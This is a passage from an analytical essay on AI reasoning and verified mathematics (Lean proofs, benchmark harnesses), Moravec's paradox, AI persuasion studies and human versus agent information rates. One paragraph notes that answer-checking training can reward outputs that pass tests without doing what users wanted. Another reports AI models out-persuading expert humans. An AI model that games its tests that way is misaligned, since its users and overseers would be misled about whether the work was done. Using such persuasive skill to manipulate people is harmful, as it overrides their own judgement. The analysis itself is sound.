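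- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule determines each one, while a river crossing may take few moves but a lot of search.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The objection about output length explains less, because accuracy collapsed at disk counts whose solutions still fit within the limit. At roughly ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13. When the prompt asked for a program that prints the moves, rather than the moves themselves, models wrote correct programs for 15 disks. They could therefore produce the algorithm even when they couldn't carry out its steps themselves.

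Later tests separated these explanations. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) removed the impossible river crossings in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, models could solve instances with more than 100 pairs. They also let models work through the Tower of Hanoi in short stages to reduce the effect of output length, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks.

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built on language models had completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. For each move, the system called the model several times, asking for a single move from the current position, and accepted an answer once it led the others by enough votes. Without such correction, even an average of one error per million moves would spoil about 65% of attempts.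 Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the test measured whether the system could carry out a long procedure, not whether it could discover one. The result shows that systems that correct their steps can avoid the collapse.

### Calling exact tools

A language model doesn't have to do its own arithmetic. It can write a short program, or a formula for a SAT solver, in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A calculation of a million steps takes a single call, and the model's errors don't compound over those steps.

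An exact tool prevents calculation errors, but the model still has to translate the problem into the correct formula. Suppose a shop cuts a price of $100 by 20% and then raises it by 20%. If the model writes "100 − 20 + 20", the tool will calculate exactly 100, but the new price is $96.

### Training on answers a program can check

Developers can also make the model itself more reliable through reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, the program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer, or run tests on a piece of code.

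One common training method has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training makes the text of the two correct attempts more likely and that of the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that this kind of training raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

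This training rewards any output that scores well, even a flawed one. A model can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out, and a program can pass every test without doing what its users wanted. A scoring program that checks only the final answer does not penalize faulty reasoning in the steps before it.

### Proofs that a machine checks, and AlphaProof

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof. One simple example is the theorem that if a and b are even, so is a + b. In a proof assistant, "a is even" can mean that a = 2m for some whole number m, and likewise b = 2n for some whole number n. To prove the theorem, someone has to supply a whole number k with a + b = 2k. The number m + n works because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and the assistant accepts the proof only after checking that equation. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers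 ask*, such tools use a correspondence between logic and programming in which a proposition is a type of data and a proof is a program that produces data of that type. In Lean, a small part of the software called the kernel does the final checking.

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, was an early success in combining a neural network with a proof assistant, Lean. The developers used a language model to translate about a million problems into tens of millions of formal statements in Lean. A bad translation did little harm, because it still gave AlphaProof a precise statement to prove or disprove. The network then proposed proof steps and estimated which approaches were promising. Lean applied each step, rejected the invalid ones and returned what was left to prove. Successful proofs became training material for the next round.

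In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of each and trained on them before it found a proof.

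A language model that is usually wrong can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. If one attempted proof in a hundred is correct and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts will include at least one correct proof 99.996% of the time. An exact checker can find the correct proofs automatically, whereas without one, somebody has to pick out about ten correct proofs from among 990 wrong ones. The checker can also supply rewards for training. Much of the work in mathematics and programming can be checked this way, so both fields benefit during training and when selecting answers. Testing a hypothesis in biology may take months in the laboratory, and testing a business plan may take years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the recent proofs doesn't extend far beyond mathematics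 and coding.

### From set problems to open ones

FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers the problem writers know and a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI corrected the collection in June 2026 and kept 43 Tier 4 problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

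Unsolved problems are harder. FrontierMath also has a set of open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 in a run with a fixed budget. Solving two such questions would be a good result for a mathematician, but it also shows that a near-perfect score on Tier 4 is a poor guide to the success rate on open problems.

Checking that a solution is correct doesn't show that it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he had marked them as open because he personally didn't know of a solution. By May 2026 OpenAI had a stronger claim, a resolution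 of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI describes the conjecture as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, and some are only partial solutions, so these figures don't give a simple success rate.

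### How thoroughly people have checked the results of 2026

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to test AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the mathematicians' statement?
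2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, or has someone changed a definition along the way?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed all four. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the statement already in the library, which experts had previously examined, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal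 proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one checker went through the complete exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. According to Torres, written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a person more than 5,000 days at 50 pages a day. If an author made errors independently, at an average rate of one per 17 million lines, a file of that length would have only a 37% chance of being free of errors. Lean lets an author find and replace a faulty line before the proof is finished.

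Acceptance by mathematicians takes longer. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, so the listing doesn't imply a known fault in the proof.

OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory shows why Buzzard's question about the meaning of the statement matters. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and another of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks for a proof that it exists as a sound mathematical object and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that it exists. On 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists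 accepted the proof after checking that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disagreed in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He quoted a passage in the official problem description that says a weak kind of existence does not count unless the proof also establishes further properties, and argued that OpenAI had proved only the weak kind. His objection is about whether the proof answers the prize question, not about its logic.

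### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Institute asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions always stays smooth, and accepts an answer to any of four versions of the question. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof that smooth motion can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the proof concerns a fluid driven by an outside force. The fluid starts at rest, the force is smooth, and a vortex shrinks and speeds up until the solution breaks down in finite time. Two of the four versions allow such a force, so the result would count as a negative answer to the prize problem. It doesn't settle what happens without an outside force.

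As many as 10,000 agents worked on the proof at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The Lean version took another 17 hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) relays an estimate by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that the computation would have cost about $22 million at retail prices. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year with help from AI tools. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents hadn't seen this work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

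*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments. In one lemma, the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. The two also differ in a bound on the effect of pressure.

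A small test shows how a mismatch of this kind can hide an error. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean rightly accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

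Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than solving the halting problem. Like other results of this kind, this one concerns a method that works in every case. It doesn't prevent experts from comparing one paper with one file. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen says he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has stronger support than the 166-page paper. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it.

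### Results with weaker checks

Most of the 722 manuscripts have less support than this. Buzzard found that about 45% came with some Lean code, and that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on it. He counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem (quoted on Mathstodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result.

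A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The withdrawals alone don't give an error rate, because the other manuscripts may contain undiscovered errors.

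A newer Navier–Stokes claim also has weak support so far. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster published a paper arguing that a fluid can break down with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the team hadn't yet released.

Checks can expose errors in human proofs too. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

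These results involved very different amounts of human guidance. Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a single prompt each, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps in parts of the argument where he said he was not yet an expert. The October manuscripts are therefore better evidence of what models can do with little guidance, although the Riemann proof has passed far stricter checks.

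## Are machines ahead only in logic, calculation and communication?

Step 4 of the argument is that machines lead mainly in logic, calculation and communication. People who defend similar claims often appeal to Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that programmers could get computers to play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but found it difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

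### Moravec's explanation and his landscape

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. In a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that the brain's sensory and motor regions hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, people find reasoning hard because their brains have had little time to adapt to it, not because it is especially difficult in itself.

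Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared human vision and calculation in computer instructions per second. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. By his estimate, a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than one instruction a second. A slow computer could therefore beat a person at arithmetic but fall far short of human vision.

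He pictured human abilities as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. He compared improving computers to water slowly flooding the land. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century. On this view, step 4 describes which human abilities computers had matched at one date.

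### Is the paradox a general law?

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of the evolutionary explanation but points out that a skill's age isn't enough to explain why machines lag at it. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers do it with far greater bandwidth than people. Erdil adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent to meet the first, and communication fails the second because an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly.

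Erdil also explains why the pattern seems surprising. Natural selection leaves little variation in skills it has heavily optimised, and people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how much people's performance varies. Almost everyone can walk across a room and few people can prove a new theorem, so walking looks easy. If this is right, tasks where the best people far outperform the average person should be among the first machines take over.

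Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox and that it comes from a biased choice of tasks. Judging the brightness of an image is easy for both people and computers, and deciphering a lost script is hard for both. Football is easy for people and hard for robots, while searching the web is hard for people and easy for computers. Across these four tasks, difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. Without the first two, every task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan thinks AI researchers do leave out tasks that are easy for both or hopeless for both, because they don't find them interesting.

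Narayanan also objects that researchers stopped citing computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox after neural networks running on graphics chips made dramatic progress at recognising objects around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind this progress already existed when Moravec published his book. Narayanan doubts that reasoning is a single skill that is easy for machines. A chess program has complete rules and gets immediate feedback, but nobody can quickly and accurately tell a machine which of a million legal arguments are good.

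These objections rule out treating the paradox as a law or using it to forecast progress. They don't refute the narrower historical claim that, for several decades, computers did formal work that most people find hard but failed at perceptual tasks that nearly everyone can do.

### Persuasion

Moravec placed social interaction among the human abilities hardest for machines to match. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested one part of it, persuasion, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026 that has since been revised. It describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The team registered its plans for all four before collecting data.

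In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead. The table gives each human group's effect relative to the control group, and how much further the AI models moved opinion:

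| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect in the next experiment was 9.7 points, but the AI's was still 4.1 points larger.

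The AI's speed explains most of its lead over the experts. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

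This part of the lead is an example of step 3, the speed of exchanging information. But speed doesn't explain why the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters. Matching them takes knowledge and skill in argument, which are outside logic, calculation and communication.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

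Most of these effects faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The experiments involved strangers exchanging text, so they don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser on the doorstep or a trusted friend.

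### Vision and protein structure

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but according to Erdil they took until the 2010s to become as good as people, though not better, at marking every cat in a photograph.

Machines have a clearer lead in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and finding its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted shapes from the order of the amino acids with a median error of about one angstrom, roughly the width of an atom. The next best entry's median error was 2.8 angstroms. AlphaFold needed heavy computation, but the other entrants had computers too, and it did better because of what it had learned from known structures. This is inductive reasoning, which Fitts and his colleagues listed in 1951 as something humans did better than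 machines.

### Dexterity and learning from few examples

The case for a human lead in manual work rests partly on forecasts. In December 2024, Erdil expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer than programmers or mathematicians, because their jobs demand perception and dexterity. This seems right so far, since nobody sells a robot that can do a plumber's job. Narayanan warns that a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in computer vision. He also considers self-driving cars much safer than human drivers, which would already put machines ahead in one task that combines perception and movement. But plumbing requires handling objects of many shapes in awkward places, which is more varied than the steering, accelerating and braking that driving requires.

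People also learn language from far less data. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by age 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words. Erdil infers that the brain has better learning algorithms for some tasks, because today's AI systems already use at least as much computation as the brain and much more data.

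A child may start with some knowledge inherited from evolution, but the genome is too small to hold most of what an adult knows. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes, while the brain's connections could store about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution could still have supplied the brain's general design, its method of learning and some instincts.

People also keep learning after childhood. In the podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (Burger, Ahmad and Fusi), Doug Burger of Microsoft Research describes someone who repairs an uneven basement step, then stumbles on it out of habit, but adjusts by the third or fourth trip. Subutai Ahmad, whose company Numenta bases AI designs on neuroscience, adds that people can update one piece of knowledge without disturbing the rest, which he says current models can't do. These are expert opinions and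 an anecdote, but the difference in training data is large enough to support the general point.

### Long tasks on a computer

The human lead in long office tasks is easier to measure. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a set of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, comparing receipts with emails and bank records, and finding employee details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain.

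In June 2026 the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available marks with partial work counted. The scoring program makes about 27 checks per task. If an agent had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each check, it would pass all 27 less than once in ten million attempts. The much higher completion rate shows that the agent could handle some tasks from beginning to end, while others went badly wrong.

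Most failures came from forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived during the work, guessing instead of asking the user, and skipping final checks, rather than from trouble with clicking or writing code. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but neither completed any that took more than 163 minutes. The team had two people work through each task and removed those that proved infeasible, so people can do the tasks that remain.

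The 20.6% may already be out of date. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a section headed "The world's best computer use model". Scores also depend on the tools an agent has. In August, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) described an agent that could use text commands as well as the mouse and keyboard on the same 108 tasks, while the main official entries typically used only the mouse and keyboard.

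### How quickly ARC-AGI-3 dated

In March 2026, people also had a clear lead over AI models in learning unfamiliar games. That month the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, discover the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. They score higher for finishing levels in fewer actions, measured against a human baseline. People can solve every game, but the best AI model scored 0.50% at the release.

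By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra under the foundation's standard conditions, the fairest figure to compare with the earlier scores.

The same announcement included a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can remember. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

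OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July how much memory matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

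TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses, so comparing them, as many reports did, exaggerates the improvement between the models. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness.

The adapter may be the fairer condition for a comparison with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. With the adapter and at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed the level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% isn't typical of people either.

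Astra's results qualify the claim that people learn from fewer examples. A model may need trillions of words of training and then learn a new game from less experience than a person does. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Which machines does "mainly" describe?

Step 4 describes conventional programs fairly well. On Edge, Moravec called computers "shallow bowls" despite their successes at chess and theorem proving, and those successes count as computation or exact logic. The list should include at least one more advantage, exact storage and recall, because a conventional database can hold and retrieve far more records than any person can.

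Step 4 is false of language models. They are unreliable at long chains of exact logic without checking or outside tools, so their supposed strength in logic depends partly on that help. They also lead in areas other than logic, calculation and communication. Speed explains some of this, including most of their lead over expert persuaders, but it can't explain Astra's results in the games, which were compared by number of actions rather than time taken.

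Step 5 is therefore easier to defend, but the remaining weaknesses could prevent a machine collective from completing a large project. If one agent loses track of its instructions during a three-hour task, a thousand copies of it may make the same mistake.

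## How much faster can machines exchange information than people?

Testing step 3 requires a measure that works for both people and machines, and the information rate does.

### Measuring a typist

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from most of a century and concluded that people get through about 10 bits a second in almost any task. Their main example is a fast typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute:

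2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, arrived at the figure of 1 bit a character in 1951 by estimating how well the preceding text predicts the next letter of English. The figure is far below a typewriter's maximum of 6.5 bits because most letters are easy to guess. Typists also rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply if they have to type random characters. Meister explained the result differently to The Transmitter, saying that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second. That is about 10 bits, since 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰.

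The general formula is I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A) is the uncertainty about a person's next action, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context, including what the task requires. Suppose a task calls for one of two equally likely keys, and the typist hits the wrong one 10% of the time. H(A) is 1 bit and H(A|C) is 0.47 bits, so each keystroke conveys only 0.53 bits. The task also determines which differences count. Pressing another key changes the text, but pressing the same key a millisecond later doesn't, so the variation in timing is noise.

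Few people type 120 words a minute. According to The New York Times (2024), 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51, or about 4 bits a second.

### Why the human figures disagree

Zheng and Meister's other estimates range from about 5 to 50 bits a second. These are some of them:

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes, a world record |
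| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 | Reaction times with different numbers of lights |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English narration | 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds |
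| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 | Information density × speaking rate |

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving offers a test of whether slow hands are the main limit on how fast people handle information. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. The record holder memorized the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, put on the blindfold, and solved the cube in about 7 seconds. If his hands had been the main limit, solving should have taken much longer than memorizing.

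The table gives two rates for speech, 13 and 39 bits a second. The lower rate assumes a pace recommended for comfortable listening and Shannon's estimate of 1 bit a character. Zheng and Meister consider the higher rate an overestimate because it ignores much of the redundancy in language, as the study it comes from acknowledges. The reading rate may also be too high, since it corresponds to 340 to 540 words a minute and assumes that the reader takes in every letter the eyes pass over.

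In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, so each extra bit adds the same amount of time. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Paul Fitts, the editor of the Fitts list, extended this approach to movement. He measured the difficulty of hitting a target in bits, using the formula log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Moving a hand 16 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide is a 4-bit task, and doing it in 0.4 seconds gives a rate of 10 bits a second. His practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits a second.

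In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that the mental process that selects what to attend to handles only 3 to 4 bits a second. They based this on tests that varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. By contrast, in the key-pressing experiments of *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), each extra bit added only 32 milliseconds to the response. That would be a rate of about 31 bits a second, but it leaves out the fixed time that every reaction takes. Reaction times also varied when every step in a sequence carried the same amount of information, so people were responding to patterns that a count of bits per step misses.

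Zheng and Meister consider some of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two, and at least one looks wrong. They estimate 7 bits a second for top Tetris players, assuming 36 equally likely placements for each piece and three or four pieces a second. Those assumptions give 16 to 21 bits a second, since log₂ 36 is about 5.2. But even at 50 bits a second, a person would be extremely slow compared with a computer network.

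### Criticism of the 10-bit figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument for conscious tasks convincing. Meister accepts that the figure mostly covers conscious processing. He says in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that faster unconscious learning or responding is possible in principle, but that he has seen no evidence of it.

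Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the figure of 10 bits a second is so low because it counts choices between actions, not the work of carrying them out. A person solving a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second about which face to turn, while the fingers, muscles and sense of touch handle a great deal of detail that isn't counted. Jiang also notes that the measurements all come from people using their ordinary senses and bodies, so they can't rule out faster thought that never affects behaviour. It is therefore safer to call 10 bits a second a limit on what people do than on what they think.

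A more general objection is that information theory deals with all the messages someone might send, whereas people usually care about the meaning of one particular message. For example, a true sentence and a false one can contain the same number of bits. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Shannon warned against applying his theory too freely outside communication engineering.

These objections matter less for step 3 than for the study of the brain. People can't send one another the signals that keep them upright, and unexpressed thoughts don't help a colleague. A reasonable estimate for exchange between people is 10 to 40 bits a second.

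### How fast agents write

A token is about four characters of English, so a language model agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces 400 characters a second, or about 400 bits at the same one bit per character. That is 40 times the fast typist's rate and 30 times the rate of English narration.

Actual speeds vary with the model and the hardware. Commercial services commonly deliver from about 50 to a few hundred tokens a second, and specialised chips exceed 1,000 with some models, which gives a range of roughly 200 to 4,000 bits a second. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a direct comparison on one task. By Zheng and Meister's method, their AI wrote at least 1,500 bits a second, more than 500 times as fast as the elite debaters, who wrote under 3 bits a second, including the time they spent reading and thinking.

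Assuming 1 bit per character may overestimate the information in a message between agents, because a receiver that is a copy of the sender is very good at predicting what the sender will write. If both agents run the same model on the same input and always pick the most probable token, the receiver could generate the whole message itself, so the message would convey nothing new. Agents gain more from exchanging messages when they have seen different documents or tried different approaches.

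Much of the text an agent writes is also private reasoning that other agents never see. If nine-tenths of its tokens are private, an agent that writes 400 bits a second sends only 40 bits a second to others, about as much as the highest estimate for human speech.

### How fast agents read

Language models read much faster than they write. A model has to finish writing each token before it can start the next, but the tokens of an incoming message are all available at once, so the hardware can process many of them in parallel.

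A model with 70 billion weights, running on a server with eight H100 chips, needs about two operations per weight to process each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ in total. The eight chips can perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if they achieve half of that, the model reads about 29,000 tokens a second. When the model writes one token at a time, the chips must fetch all the weights from memory for each token, about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Their combined memory can supply about 27,000 gigabytes a second, which limits a single conversation to about 190 tokens a second. The server therefore reads about 150 times as fast as it writes in a single conversation. It can serve many conversations at once by using each fetched weight for all of them, but that doesn't make each one faster.

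At 4 bits a token, 29,000 tokens a second is about 115,000 bits a second, or about 2,500 to 4,000 times the human reading rate. The server could process a 100,000-word novel in under five seconds, ignoring the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text. A person reading 28 to 45 characters a second would need three to five hours.

This figure measures how fast a model takes in text, not how well it understands it. Zheng and Meister count only information that affects how a person performs a task, and by that standard a model's reading rate might be far lower. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 had read their instructions in full and still forgot some of them. People have the same problem to a lesser degree, since speed readers can reach about 60 characters a second but understand less of the text.

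### How little of the network text uses

Even an agent's writing speed is tiny compared with the capacity of the links between computers. These are approximate figures for links of the kind that connect H100 chips, and for a long-distance cable:

| Link | Raw bandwidth each way | Delay each way |
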